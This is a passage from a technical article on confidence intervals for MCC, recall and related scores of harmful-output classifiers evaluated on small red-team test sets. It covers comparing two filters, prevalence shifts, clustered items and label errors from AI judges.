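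The separate version has an advantage for red-team sets. If a team decides in advance to include exactly ten harmful items out of 300, the evaluator can fix prevalence at 10/300 instead of estimating it. The evaluator can also use the prevalence expected in real traffic to estimate MCC there.

Tötsch and Hoffmann applied their method to 24 published classifiers from chemistry, biology and medicine, all with fewer than 500 test samples. Only one of the original publications had quantified its uncertainty. The credible intervals for recall and similar rates were often more than 20 percentage points wide, and some exceeded 60. One classifier of cocaine purity correctly classified all 26 high-purity samples, but the credible interval for its recall still went down to 89 percent. It classified 6 of 8 low-purity samples correctly, which gave an interval of 43 to 95 percent.

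They also point out a mistake in an earlier Bayesian method by Olivier Caelen. Caelen drew cell probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution, used them to generate a new table of the original size, and computed the score from that table. This adds the sampling error of a second test to the uncertainty about the true score, so the interval is too wide. The wider interval is still useful for predicting what another team would find if it repeated the test with the same number of items.

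### What the added counts cost

Pseudo-counts and flat priors can shift the estimates. Adding one item to each cell lowers the harmful-class MCC in the running example from 0.690 to 0.653, because half of the added items are errors. The false-positive rate changes more in relative terms, rising by about a third, from 3 in 290 to 4 in 292. A prior that is flat for recall also isn't flat for MCC. By symmetry, the Dirichlet prior gives a classifier equal probability of being worse or better than random guessing, which few evaluators would believe about a classifier trained for the task.

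The size of the added count matters most when there is little data. If an evaluator uses half a count per cell in the Bayesian method, the lower limit after a perfect test is 0.83 instead of 0.76. Both choices are standard, and the data can't be used to choose between them.

The problem gets worse with more classes, because the number of cells in the confusion matrix grows with the square of the number of classes and most of those cells count errors. The last column below shows the effect on a class with ten members, seven of which the classifier recognized.

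| Classes | Items added at one per cell | Errors among them | Recall of 0.70 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 36 | 30 | 0.50 |

Adding one count to each cell of the three-grade running table lowers R_K from 0.681 to 0.646 and the macro-averaged MCC from 0.678 to 0.630. The nine artificial answers shift R_K by more than half a standard error. With six classes, the same adjustment adds 36 answers, and a classifier that got 277 of 300 items right would see its accuracy fall from 0.92 to 0.84.

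One could use smaller counts, such as a total of four items spread over all cells. But with 36 cells each would get only 0.11, which provides little protection when a class happens to have a perfect score. Another option is to put more of the added weight on the diagonal, because trained classifiers are usually right. Tötsch and Hoffmann encourage evaluators to use such prior knowledge when they have it. Bowyer and colleagues are more wary, because the knowledge may be unreliable and the choice can look arbitrary. Their caution seems justified here, since a developer testing its own safety classifier has an interest in an optimistic prior. The simplest solution is to merge the other grades and compute the interval for harmful against the rest, where only four cells need a count.

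### The methods side by side

The table gives each method's interval for the harmful-class MCC and the scores used to test that method in the studies above or in the simulations of the delta and Fisher intervals.

| Method | 7 of 10 caught, 3 false alarms | 10 of 10 caught, no false alarms | Scores tested in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain delta | 0.45 to 0.92 | 1 to 1 | MCC and its multiclass versions |
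| Fisher's z | 0.38 to 0.86 | none | MCC and its multiclass versions |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.40 to 0.90 | 1 to 1 | MCC (plot only), F1, proportions |
| Basic bootstrap | 0.48 to 0.98 | 1 to 1 | MCC (plot only), F1, proportions |
| BCa bootstrap | 0.36 to 0.89 | none | MCC (plot only), F1, proportions |
| Bootstrap with one pseudo-count per cell | 0.39 to 0.85 | 0.76 to 1 | F1, proportions |
| Bayesian, one count per cell | 0.41 to 0.84 | 0.76 to 0.99 | F1, proportions |
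| Fisher's z with half a count per cell | 0.37 to 0.84 | 0.70 to 0.99 | none |

The choice of method matters much less for the original table than for the perfect sample. For the original table, every method puts the lower limit between 0.36 and 0.41, except the plain delta interval and the basic bootstrap, which both lie too high. Only three methods handle the perfect sample, and they are the three that nobody has tested on MCC.

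Evaluators can run that test themselves. *Never mind the metrics -- what about the uncertainty?* (2022) points out that only 176,851 two-class tables are possible with 100 items. With 300 items there are about 4.6 million, which a computer can list in full. For any assumed set of true cell probabilities, an evaluator can compute the interval for each table and add up the probabilities of the tables whose interval contains the true MCC. The sum is the exact coverage. The Bayesian and bootstrap methods need thousands of random draws per table, but the evaluator can skip tables with negligible probability, which make up most of the total when the harmful class is rare.

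Until someone does this, Fisher's z is the best-tested interval for a harmful-class MCC below 1, and the pseudo-count bootstrap is a reasonable substitute when the MCC is exactly 1. The Clopper-Pearson interval for recall is worth reporting with either one, because its coverage is guaranteed for independent items, however few are harmful.

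## How can two classifiers be compared on the same small test set?

An evaluator often has to choose between two classifiers, such as a current misuse filter and a proposed replacement. Running both on the same items makes the comparison fairer, because unusually hard items then lower both scores. It also makes the scores statistically dependent, and computing a separate confidence interval for each score doesn't account for that dependence.

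Let classifier A be the one in the running example, with an MCC of 0.690 for the harmful class. Classifier B is the better one from earlier, with 9 hits, 1 false alarm, 1 miss and an MCC of 0.897. Suppose that both graded the same 300 answers:

| True class | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 7 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Not harmful | 287 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

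B avoids four of A's six errors and makes no new ones. The difference in MCC is 0.207.

### What overlapping intervals show

The Fisher's z intervals are 0.379 to 0.861 for A and 0.623 to 0.975 for B. Requiring intervals not to overlap is too strict a test for a real difference, although readers often use it. The plain intervals, with standard errors of 0.120 and 0.073, would separate only if the scores differed by more than 1.96 × (0.120 + 0.073) = 0.377. Two independent scores are rarely off by their full margins of error in opposite directions at once. If each classifier had its own test set, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.120² + 0.073²) = 0.140, and a difference of 0.275 would be enough. Because A and B share test items, 0.197 is enough here.

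Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *cocor*, warn against the related mistake of concluding that two correlations differ because one is significant and the other is not. If B passes a required lower limit of 0.4 and A narrowly fails it, an evaluator who treats this as evidence that B is better makes the same mistake. The evaluator needs a confidence interval for the difference between the two scores.

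### The plain interval for a difference

The delta method gives the variance of the difference as

variance of (B − A) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance

To get the covariance, one multiplies each answer's slope for A by its slope for B, averages the products over the test set and divides by 300. This works because each classifier's slopes average zero. A's slopes are 9.00 for a hit and −11.01 for a miss or false alarm. B's corresponding slopes are 3.00 and −14.02. An error that both classifiers make contributes +154, and a harmful answer that only B catches contributes −33.

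The covariance between the two scores is 0.0048, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.55. The standard error of the difference is 0.100, and the plain interval runs from 0.010 to 0.403. The interval just excludes zero, but the four answers on which the classifiers disagree account for 70 percent of the variance.

The separate confusion tables don't contain enough information for this calculation. If B's miss and false alarm had been on answers that A got right, both tables would be unchanged, but the correlation would be −0.08 and the interval would run from −0.078 to 0.491. Evaluators who want to allow later comparisons should therefore publish the prediction for every item.

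*Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* has an example of this problem with classifiers that recognize enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase the activity of genes. A new classifier had an MCC of 0.514 on 400 sequences, against 0.460 to 0.496 for three older ones. Itaya and colleagues had only each classifier's own error rates, so they calculated intervals for the difference in MCC under the possible overlaps between the classifiers' errors. The interval included zero in almost every case.

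### Why a difference of z values is not enough

Fisher's z improved the interval for a single score, so it is tempting to subtract the two z values, build an interval around the result and transform its limits back. The z values are 1.454 for B and 0.847 for A, a difference of 0.607. But tanh(0.607) is 0.542, while the scores differ by only 0.207. In general, for scores r_A and r_B with z values z_A and z_B,

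tanh(z_B − z_A) = (r_B − r_A) / (1 − r_A × r_B)

A given difference in z can therefore correspond to many differences in score. For example, scores of 0.897 and 0.690 differ by 0.607 in z, and so do scores of 0.542 and 0.

The teaching page *Confidence Interval, Difference between Independent Correlations* makes this mistake with correlations of 0.55 and 0.42. It converts the limits for the z difference back to −0.15 and 0.45 and presents them as limits for the difference between the correlations. The back-transformed center is 0.17 instead of 0.13, a modest error that grows as the correlations approach 1.

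*Comparing Correlated Correlation Coefficients* (Meng, Rosenthal and Rubin, 1992) avoids the problem by leaving the interval on the z scale. This interval can be used to test whether two correlations are equal, because equal z values mean equal correlations, but it doesn't give the size of the difference on the original scale. Diedenhofen and Musch's R package, also called cocor, labels it as an interval for the difference between correlations. In their example, the interval is centered on −0.229, the difference in z, although the correlations differ by −0.218.

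### Zou's method

Zou (2007), in *Toward using confidence intervals to compare correlations*, found a way to keep the asymmetry of the Fisher intervals without transforming the difference. The lowest plausible difference arises when B's true score is near its lower limit and A's is near its upper limit. The distances from the scores to these two limits therefore indicate how large the errors are in that direction. If l and u are the limits of each separate interval and c is the correlation between the scores, then

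lower limit = (r_B − r_A) − √[(r_B − l_B)² + (u_A − r_A)² − 2c(r_B − l_B)(u_A − r_A)]

upper limit = (r_B − r_A) + √[(u_B − r_B)² + (r_A − l_A)² − 2c(u_B − r_B)(r_A − l_A)]

The distances for the lower limit are 0.274 for B and 0.171 for A. With c = 0.55, the square root is 0.229, so the lower limit is 0.207 − 0.229 = −0.022. The upper limit is 0.482. If both separate intervals were plain delta intervals, the formula would give the plain delta interval for the difference.

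Zou's calculations assume normally distributed data, but the combination step does not, so Itaya and colleagues could adapt the method to MCC by using delta-method variances for both the separate intervals and c. Standard software may not use these variances. For the labels in the running example, Zou's original normal-theory formulas give an interval of 0.161 to 0.262, about a fifth as wide as it should be.

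When the classifiers have separate test sets, c is zero and the last term disappears. Donner and Zou (2002) used this approach for a version of kappa in *Interval Estimation for a Difference Between Intraclass Kappa Statistics*, and coverage stayed close to 95 percent with only 25 subjects per group. The intervals can still be very wide. With true kappas of 0.8 and 0.6 and a prevalence of 10 percent, even an interval 0.4 wide requires 278 subjects per group.

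### The modified transformation

Itaya and colleagues also tried transforming the difference itself. A difference x between two correlations lies between −2 and 2, so they halve it before applying artanh:

g(x) = ½ ln[(2 + x)/(2 − x)]

The slope of this function is 2/(4 − x²). For classifiers A and B, the calculation is as follows:

1. Transform the difference: g(0.207) = 0.104.
2. Multiply the standard error by the slope: 0.100 × 0.505 = 0.051.
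3. Go 1.96 of these standard errors to either side, from 0.004 to 0.203.
4. Apply tanh to each limit and double the result, which gives 0.009 to 0.401.

The transformation g can be inverted because it has only one input, unlike a difference of two z values. But it changes almost nothing, because most differences of interest are close to zero, where artanh is nearly linear.

| Method | Interval for the difference |
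|---|---|
| Plain delta | 0.010 to 0.403 |
| Modified transformation | 0.009 to 0.401 |
| Zou's method | −0.022 to 0.482 |

Zou's interval is 28 percent wider than the plain one and is the only one of the three that includes zero.

### How the three intervals perform

Itaya and colleagues tested all three methods on a million simulated test sets per setting. The table shows the percentage coverage of the 95 percent intervals at a prevalence of 10 percent. "Modified" means the modified transformation.

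| True MCCs | Plain, n = 50 | Zou, n = 50 | Modified, n = 50 | Plain, n = 100 | Zou, n = 100 | Modified, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 90.4 | 91.8 | 91.2 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 93.1 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 90.9 | 93.0 | 91.6 | 93.0 | 93.7 | 93.3 |
| 0.4 and 0.8 | 90.3 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 93.0 | 94.3 | 93.2 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 92.3 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 93.9 | 95.7 | 94.1 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 91.9 | 96.1 | 92.3 | 93.7 | 96.7 | 93.9 |
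| 0.8 and 0.8 | 90.3 | 94.2 | 90.5 | 93.3 | 98.9 | 93.4 |

The modified transformation improves on the plain interval everywhere, but by at most 0.8 percentage points. When both true scores are 0.8 and the test set has 50 items, the improvement is only 0.2 points, which brings the figure to 90.5 percent.

Zou's method seems much better in that setting, with 94.2 percent coverage, but it was unusable in 150,903 of the million trials, compared with 5,318 for each of the other two methods. It needs a Fisher interval for both classifiers, so it fails if either one has a perfect score. Counting unusable trials as misses lowers coverage to 80.0 percent for Zou's method and 90.0 percent for the modified transformation.

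At 100 items, Zou's method fails in only 2 percent of trials, but its coverage of 98.9 percent is too high, so it would miss some real differences that a narrower interval could detect. At 500 items, its coverage is still 95.9 percent, compared with 94.8 percent for the other two methods.

A less visible defect of the plain and modified intervals is that both shrink to the single point 0 when the two classifiers agree on every item, because the estimated difference and its standard error are then both zero. Given the true probabilities, this is expected in about 3 percent of the 50-item test sets when both scores are 0.8. The point 0 is correct there only because the simulation gave the classifiers equal true scores.

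Itaya and colleagues found it hard to choose between Zou's method and the modified transformation. When Zou's method can be computed, it seems the better choice for a safety team deciding whether to replace a filter, since wrongly concluding that a new filter is better is probably worse than asking for more data.

### More than two classes

Tamura and colleagues extended the plain interval and the modified transformation to multiclass scores, but did not try Zou's method. The covariance comes from a table of both classifiers' predictions and the true class. This table has 27 cells for three classes and 216 for six.

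In the hardest setting, one class makes up more than three-quarters of the items. With 50 items, the modified transformation raises coverage only from 89.7 to 90.1 percent for a difference in macro-averaged MCC, and from 92.1 to 92.5 percent for a difference in R_K. With 400 items, coverage is close to 95 percent for both scores.

The plain interval is adequate for larger studies. Tamura and colleagues used it to compare an image classifier with dermatologists on about 2,000 pictures of skin lesions in six categories. The classifier's macro-averaged MCC was 0.812, the dermatologists' was 0.723, and the interval for the difference was 0.056 to 0.122.

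### An exact test on the harmful items

With about ten harmful items, none of these intervals is fully reliable. McNemar's test (McNemar, 1947) is a simple fallback. Applied to the harmful items alone, it checks whether two filters have the same true recall.

The test uses only the items that exactly one filter catches. If the two recalls are equal, each of these items is equally likely to have been caught by either filter. The exact version uses the binomial distribution to compute the p-value, which is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if the recalls are equal. It doesn't use a standard error, so it works even when one filter catches everything.

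Suppose one filter catches nine of ten harmful requests and the other catches four, all of which the first also catches. The filters then disagree on five requests, and the first filter is right on all five. If each disagreement were equally likely to favor either filter, the probability of this result would be 0.5⁵ = 0.03125. Doubling it to count the opposite result as well gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0625, so recalls of 90 and 40 percent are not significantly different here at the usual 5 percent level.

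| Caught only by the better filter | Caught only by the other filter | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.070 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.039 |

The first row is for classifiers A and B. The test gives no real evidence that B is better at catching harmful answers, although the plain interval for the difference in MCC excludes zero.

A large p-value doesn't show that two filters are equally good, because the test often misses large differences. If one filter has a true recall of 90 percent, another has 60 percent, and the weaker one never catches anything the stronger one misses, a test on ten harmful items gives a p-value below 0.05 only about 5 percent of the time.

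The test also does not measure the size of the difference. Five disagreements in the same direction give a p-value of 0.0625 whether the gap in recall is 50 percentage points, as in a test set with ten harmful items, or half a point, as in one with a thousand. Evaluators should therefore report both recalls next to the p-value.

The test on harmful items also does not account for false alarms. A useless filter that flags every request would catch all ten harmful ones and appear better than a filter that catches four, with a p-value of 0.031. Running the same test on the harmless items would reveal its false alarms.

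To test MCC itself, an evaluator can swap the two classifiers' predictions on the items where they disagree, in every possible combination, and recompute the difference in MCC each time. If the classifiers were interchangeable, all these combinations would be equally likely. A and B disagree on four answers, which gives 16 combinations. Only two give a difference of at least 0.207 in either direction, so the p-value is 2/16 = 0.125. The plain interval is therefore weak evidence that B is better, even though it excludes zero.

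## What does the interval leave out when a red-team set is built by hand?

All the intervals and tests so far treat the test items as independent random draws from the traffic the classifier will face. People rarely build red-team sets that way. They decide how many harmful items to include, write several variants of one idea, keep the items that seem interesting, and mislabel some. The usual interval accounts for none of this. To judge how much each departure matters, we can compare its effect with the standard error of the harmful-class MCC in the running example, which is 0.120 for an estimate of 0.690.

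### Prevalence in the test set and in real traffic

Let R be recall, F the false-positive rate, t the prevalence and p the share of items that the classifier flags. The flagged items are a mixture of hits and false alarms:

p = Rt + F(1 − t)

The share of items that are both harmful and flagged is Rt, so the covariance between prediction and truth is Rt − pt. Substituting the formula for p turns this into t(1 − t)(R − F). Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

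MCC = (R − F) × √[t(1 − t) / (p(1 − p))]

In the running example, the classifier flags as many answers as it should, so p equals t, the square root is 1, and MCC is 0.700 − 0.010 = 0.690. The next table keeps the same recall and false-positive rate and changes only the prevalence.

| Prevalence | Share of flagged answers that are harmful | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.72 |
| 10% | 88% | 0.77 |
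| 3.3% | 70% | 0.69 |
| 1% | 41% | 0.53 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 0.21 |
| 0.01% | 0.7% | 0.07 |

At a prevalence of 0.1 percent, 100,000 answers contain 100 harmful ones. The classifier catches 70 of them and also flags about 1,030 harmless answers, which gives an MCC of 0.21. This is four standard errors below the test set's MCC of 0.69 and far outside the Fisher's z interval of 0.379 to 0.861. A larger test set with the same mix would only narrow the interval around 0.69.

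This is the main argument for reporting recall and the false-positive rate, each with its own interval. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out that prevalence affects precision but neither of these rates. Readers can compute the MCC from these two rates for whatever prevalence they expect. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for medical imaging, favors MCC but also advises researchers to check that their study's prevalence matches the target population's.

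Defenders of MCC concede much of this. In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) derive the same formula and call the prevalence of a test set "often arbitrary". In one of their examples, a classifier that gets 70 percent of each class right has an MCC of 0.4 on balanced data, while one that gets 80 percent of each class right has an MCC of only 0.3 on data with 5 percent positives. They recommend R − F instead for comparisons across datasets.

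They still recommend MCC as the default, because a high R − F, unlike a high MCC, doesn't guarantee that positive and negative predictions are both trustworthy. Their example is a classifier with a recall of 0.99 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, which gives an R − F of 0.94. At a prevalence of 0.1 percent, only 2 percent of its positive predictions are correct, and its MCC is 0.14.

That is a good reason to compute MCC at the prevalence of real traffic, but it doesn't justify an MCC computed on a red-team set with an invented prevalence. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) proposes replacing MCC with expected cost, the average penalty per item after the evaluator assigns a penalty to each kind of error. Expected cost also depends on prevalence, and safety teams may struggle to agree on the penalty for a missed harmful request.

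### Class counts chosen in advance

The earlier variance formula lets the number of harmful answers vary from one test set to the next. If a team decides in advance to use ten harmful and 290 harmless answers, that source of variation disappears. Recall and the false-positive rate are then two independent proportions, and the delta method gives

variance of MCC ≈ MCC² × [(1/(R − F) − ct)² × R(1 − R)/m₁ + (1/(R − F) + c(1 − t))² × F(1 − F)/m₀]

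where m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless items, and c = (1 − 2p)/(2p(1 − p)). In the running example the two terms in the square brackets are 0.0196 and 0.0084, so the standard error is 0.690 × √0.0280 = 0.116 instead of 0.120. Fisher's z interval becomes 0.393 to 0.856. The ordinary formula is slightly too cautious here, and an evaluator could use it without much harm.

The new formula is more useful for recomputed scores. The evaluator sets t to the prevalence in real traffic, uses the matching p, and keeps the actual class counts for m₁ and m₀. The table compares the running example with a balanced set of the same size, assuming the same recall and false-positive rate.

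| Test set | Standard error of MCC at the set's own prevalence | At 3.3% prevalence | At 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful, 290 harmless | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.071 |
| 150 harmful, 150 harmless | 0.032 | 0.091 | 0.080 |

The balanced set estimates its own MCC more than three times as precisely as the original set does. But it is slightly less precise than the original set for estimating MCC on traffic with 0.1 percent harmful answers. Nearly all answers are harmless at that prevalence, so the false-positive rate largely determines the score, and 150 harmless answers are too few to measure a rate of about 1 percent. These standard errors are rough because the balanced set would contain only one or two false positives.

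The plain interval for the recomputed MCC of 0.21 runs from about 0.07 to 0.35. Harmless answers account for 65 percent of the recomputed score's variance, compared with 30 percent at the test set's own prevalence. Another 1,000 harmless answers with the same false-positive rate would reduce the recomputed score's standard error from 0.071 to 0.050, but would hardly reduce the original score's standard error.

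### Hand-picked and adaptive items

Recomputing the score assumes that recall and the false-positive rate are the same in real traffic as in the test set. This assumption fails if the red team chose unusually hard or easy items. Suppose the classifier catches 90 percent of blunt harmful answers and 50 percent of subtle ones, and the red team included equal numbers of each. Recall is then 0.70. If only a tenth of the harmful answers in real traffic are subtle, recall there is 0.86, and the MCC at 3.3 percent prevalence is 0.79. If all of them are subtle, because attackers have learned what works, the MCC is 0.55. Either shift is about as large as the standard error, and the evaluator can't correct for it without knowing the mix of blunt and subtle answers.

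A red team that adapts its items to whatever gets past the classifier will collect more of the classifier's failures than a fixed set would contain. Recall on those items is a fair measure of resistance to that team, but a poor estimate of recall in ordinary traffic. If the team developed its items against the current filter, a replacement of equal quality will also tend to look better, because the team selected them for the current filter's mistakes.

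### Many items from one template or author

Red-teamers often produce many prompts from one template, and a classifier that misses one variant will probably miss others. Thirty variants therefore contain less information than thirty unrelated prompts. The design effect is the factor by which this clustering increases the variance of an average. For clusters of B items each, it is about

1 + ρ(B − 1)

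where ρ, the intra-class correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. If ρ is 0, the items are effectively independent. If ρ is 1, each cluster counts as a single item. Even a small ρ matters in large clusters: with ρ = 0.1 and B = 30, the design effect is 3.9, and the standard error is √3.9 = 1.97 times as large as for independent items.

In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin simulated texts by 2,000 people. The classifier's probability of being right about a text varied by person, with a mean of 0.9 and a ρ of about 0.1. Anglin repeatedly sampled between 5 and 50 people. With about 30 texts per person, a nominal 95 percent interval that ignored the clustering covered the true value only about 65 percent of the time. The design effect predicts nearly the same figure. With three texts per person,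 bootstrap intervals that ignored the clustering covered the true value about 92 percent of the time.

One remedy is to divide the number of items by the design effect and use the result as the effective sample size in a Wilson or Agresti-Coull interval. When there are few people, the differences between them are poorly estimated, so a second adjustment is needed. This adjustment multiplies the effective sample size by (1.96/t*)², where t* is the critical value of Student's t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of people. For 20 people with about 30 texts each, the Agresti-Coull interval had 93.0 percent coverage with the first adjustment alone and 94.7 percent with both.

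Suppose the ten harmful answers in the running example came from five authors, two from each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is only 1.1, but t* for five authors is 2.78, so the effective sample size drops to 4.5. The Wilson interval for recall widens from 0.40–0.89 to 0.28–0.93.

The bootstrap can also account for the clusters. A cluster bootstrap resamples whole people, and a hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the texts within each person. For 20 people with 30 texts each, and with pseudo-counts added, coverage was 91.7 percent for the cluster bootstrap and 94.7 percent for the hierarchical one. With three texts per person, the cluster bootstrap was good enough, and the hierarchical bootstrap gave intervals that were too wide.

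Anglin tested proportions, not MCC, but the delta method easily extends the idea to MCC. Bowyer and colleagues describe a clustered standard error for accuracy that adds, for every pair of items in the same cluster, the product of their deviations from the mean. For MCC, the slopes replace these deviations. If the three harmful answers that the classifier missed were variants of one prompt and everything else were independent, the standard error would rise from 0.120 to 0.150.

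Bowyer and colleagues simulated small samples of clustered questions and found that intervals based on the clustered standard error still had the wrong coverage. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster gave the right coverage, but the simulation drew its true values from that model's own prior.

It is better to avoid large clusters in the first place. With 400 texts, ρ = 0.1 and a true rate of 0.90, Anglin calculates a margin of error of 0.043 for clusters of ten and 0.093 for clusters of fifty. Clustering is harmless if the evaluator draws individual items at random from all traffic, since few will share an author. Choosing ρ is hard because, as Anglin notes, researchers still lack typical values even for psychology, so a red team would have to estimate it from its own data.

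### Errors in the reference labels

Label errors that are independent of the classifier's errors lower the MCC, as Foody found, and there is a simple formula for the size of the effect. Let s be the share of harmful items that the labeler correctly calls harmful, and α the share of harmless items that the labeler wrongly calls harmful. Imperfect labels multiply the covariance between predictions and labels by s − α, and the same factor appears in the labeler's own MCC. It follows that

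apparent MCC = true MCC × MCC of the labels against the truth

In Foody's simulation with 10 percent label errors, the labels have an MCC of 0.625. Multiplying 0.41 by 0.625 gives 0.26, the value Foody reports.

Wrongly calling harmless items harmful does the most damage when the harmful class is rare. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated a perfect diagnostic classifier whose reference labels came from a language model. At 10 percent prevalence, if the language model mislabeled 10 percent of the healthy cases, the perfect classifier had an apparent recall of only 53 percent. (The abstract pairs this figure with a 5 percent error rate, for which the correct value would be 69 percent.)

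Safety researchers now often use an AI judge to label outputs as safe or unsafe. Two recent papers compared such judges with human labels and found errors in opposite directions. In *SARSteer* (2025), the judge flagged 43 of 314 safe responses and missed 3 of 186 unsafe ones. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), it flagged 1 of 88 safe responses and missed 13 of 112 unsafe ones. The table shows how such labels would change the MCC of the running classifier if the errors were independent.

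| Source of the labels | Harmful answers called harmless | Harmless answers called harmful | Apparent MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect labeler | 0% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Invented labeler | 0% | 1% | 0.60 |
| Judge in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | 11.6% | 1.1% | 0.55 |
| Judge in *SARSteer* | 1.6% | 13.7% | 0.28 |

With the last judge, the bias is more than three times the standard error. The judge would label about 50 of the 300 answers harmful when only ten are, and the classifier's apparent recall would be 15 percent instead of 70. Foody shows that recall measured against such labels also changes with prevalence, so an evaluator can no longer assume that it applies to real traffic. Both judges may behave differently on other data, especially because their validation samples contained far more unsafe responses than the running example.

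The assumption of independent errors may also fail. All 43 responses that the judge in *SARSteer* wrongly flagged began with a clear refusal and then discussed the dangerous topic harmlessly. A harmful-output classifier could easily make the same mistake, and its apparent MCC could then be too high, as in Foody's simulations with shared errors.

Human labels are imperfect too. *MUSE* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.56 between two human annotators who judged whether a model had fully complied with a harmful request, and 0.61 between its judge and a human. *Chain of Risk* (2026) likewise found that its judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other, and concluded that the judges are a reliable substitute for people. That conclusion depends on how accurate the human labels are. If two annotators are equally accurate and make independent errors, a kappa of 0.56 implies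 that each annotator's labels have an MCC of about √0.56 ≈ 0.75 against the truth. Even a perfect classifier would then score only about 0.75 against one annotator's labels.

More test items do not remove this bias, but known error rates can. If θ is the true share of harmful items, the labeler calls a share r = sθ + α(1 − θ) harmful, and solving for θ gives

θ = (r − α)/(s − α)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies it to human labelers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges and estimate the judges' error rates from a calibration set that people have also labeled. Their interval includes both the uncertainty in those rates and the sampling error of the test set.

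The correction works poorly for rare classes. With the error rates from *SARSteer*, measured on 500 responses, the corrected prevalence in the running example would be 3.3 percent with a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. The correction also works only for a single proportion, not for an MCC. An evaluator could divide the apparent MCC by the labeler's MCC, but this requires independent errors and adds the uncertainty of a second estimate.

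*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the variance grows with 1/(s − α)², so the corrected estimate quickly becomes useless as the judge gets weaker. It also warns against using one calibration set to compare several models, because the judge may make more errors on one model's outputs than on another's.

A bootstrap can handle label errors and clustering when they occur together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point. Its interval came from 10,000 bootstrap rounds, each of which resampled whole papers, drew new error rates for the judge from its results on 164 calibration pairs, and applied the Rogan-Gladen correction. The method still assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for all comments.

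For a test set of 300 answers, it is simpler to have people recheck every answer that either the judge or the classifier labels harmful. With the error rates from *SARSteer*, that would be about 52 answers. The remaining risk is that both label a harmful answer harmless, which is unlikely unless they tend to make the same mistakes.

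## Does undercoverage change a decision about a harmful-output classifier or misuse filter?

Undercoverage matters in practice when it leads a team to approve a classifier it should have rejected. How often that happens depends on what evaluators report and on their decision rule.

### What developers report

Harmful-output classifiers and misuse filters are usually called guard models, and most papers on them report F1. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) also reports how many harmful items each model catches when it may flag at most 5 percent of safe ones, but it gives no confidence intervals. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier with the labels safe, controversial and unsafe, which are much like the grades in the running example. Its F1 tables for English benchmarks also have no confidence intervals.

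Some papers measure uncertainty. *SALLIE* (2026), which presents a detector of attacks hidden in text and images, puts Clopper-Pearson bounds on error rates of zero and compares methods with exact McNemar tests. *BanglaShield* (2026) uses 1,000 bootstrap resamples for a classifier with four severity levels. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a report by Anthropic, uses plain intervals for proportions.

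MCC is rare in this literature. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports it for a filter that screens skill files, the instruction documents that programmers install to extend AI coding agents. Kappa is more common as a measure of agreement between the people or models that label a test set, as in *MUSE*. A search of guard-model papers and laboratory reports from 2025 and 2026 found none that uses Fisher's z interval for MCC.

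| Source | Main measures | Harmful test items | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovalle and colleagues | F1, recall at a false-positive limit | 48 to 157 per category | None |
| Yang and colleagues | Recall, F1, MCC | 150 in eight categories | Standard deviation over three runs |
| *SALLIE* | F1, error rates | About 1,550 in four attack types | Clopper-Pearson for zero error rates |
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | Share of attacks blocked, refusal rate | 5,681 held-out attacks | Plain intervals |

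*SkillGate* reports an MCC of 0.803 with a standard deviation of 0.019 across three runs on the same files. This standard deviation reflects the randomness of the language model inside the filter, not sampling error. The average run has about 115 hits, 17 false alarms, 35 misses and 1,483 correct rejections. The delta method applied to these counts gives a standard error of 0.027 and a Fisher's z interval of 0.74 to 0.85.

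The choice of interval would not affect the paper's main comparison, because the filter has an MCC of 0.803 and the best competing tool has an MCC of 0.331. The comparison between two versions of the filter is less certain. Sending the language model whole files instead of short extracts lowers the MCC by only 0.009, to 0.794, and a reader would need the predictions for each file to tell whether that difference is real.

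Some claims in *Iris Content Guard* also rest on small counts. The Iris model catches more harmful responses than any rival in all 14 categories, but for sexual content it catches 51 of 52 and the best rival catches 50. For requests about chemical weapons, Iris catches 96 of 157 and the best rivals catch 103. By McNemar's exact test, this deficit would be significant at the 5 percent level only if Iris caught at most one request that the rival missed.

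Anthropic's later report on its deployed defences, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), has even smaller counts. It compares systems by the number of serious vulnerabilities red-teamers found per thousand attempts. The newest system has the lowest rate, with 1 vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, while an older one had 13 in 695,000. If the true rates were equal and the attempts independent, a result at least this favourable to the newer system would occur about 15 percent of the time. The report has other evidence for the newer system, including that no red-teamer found an attack that worked on all eight target questions.

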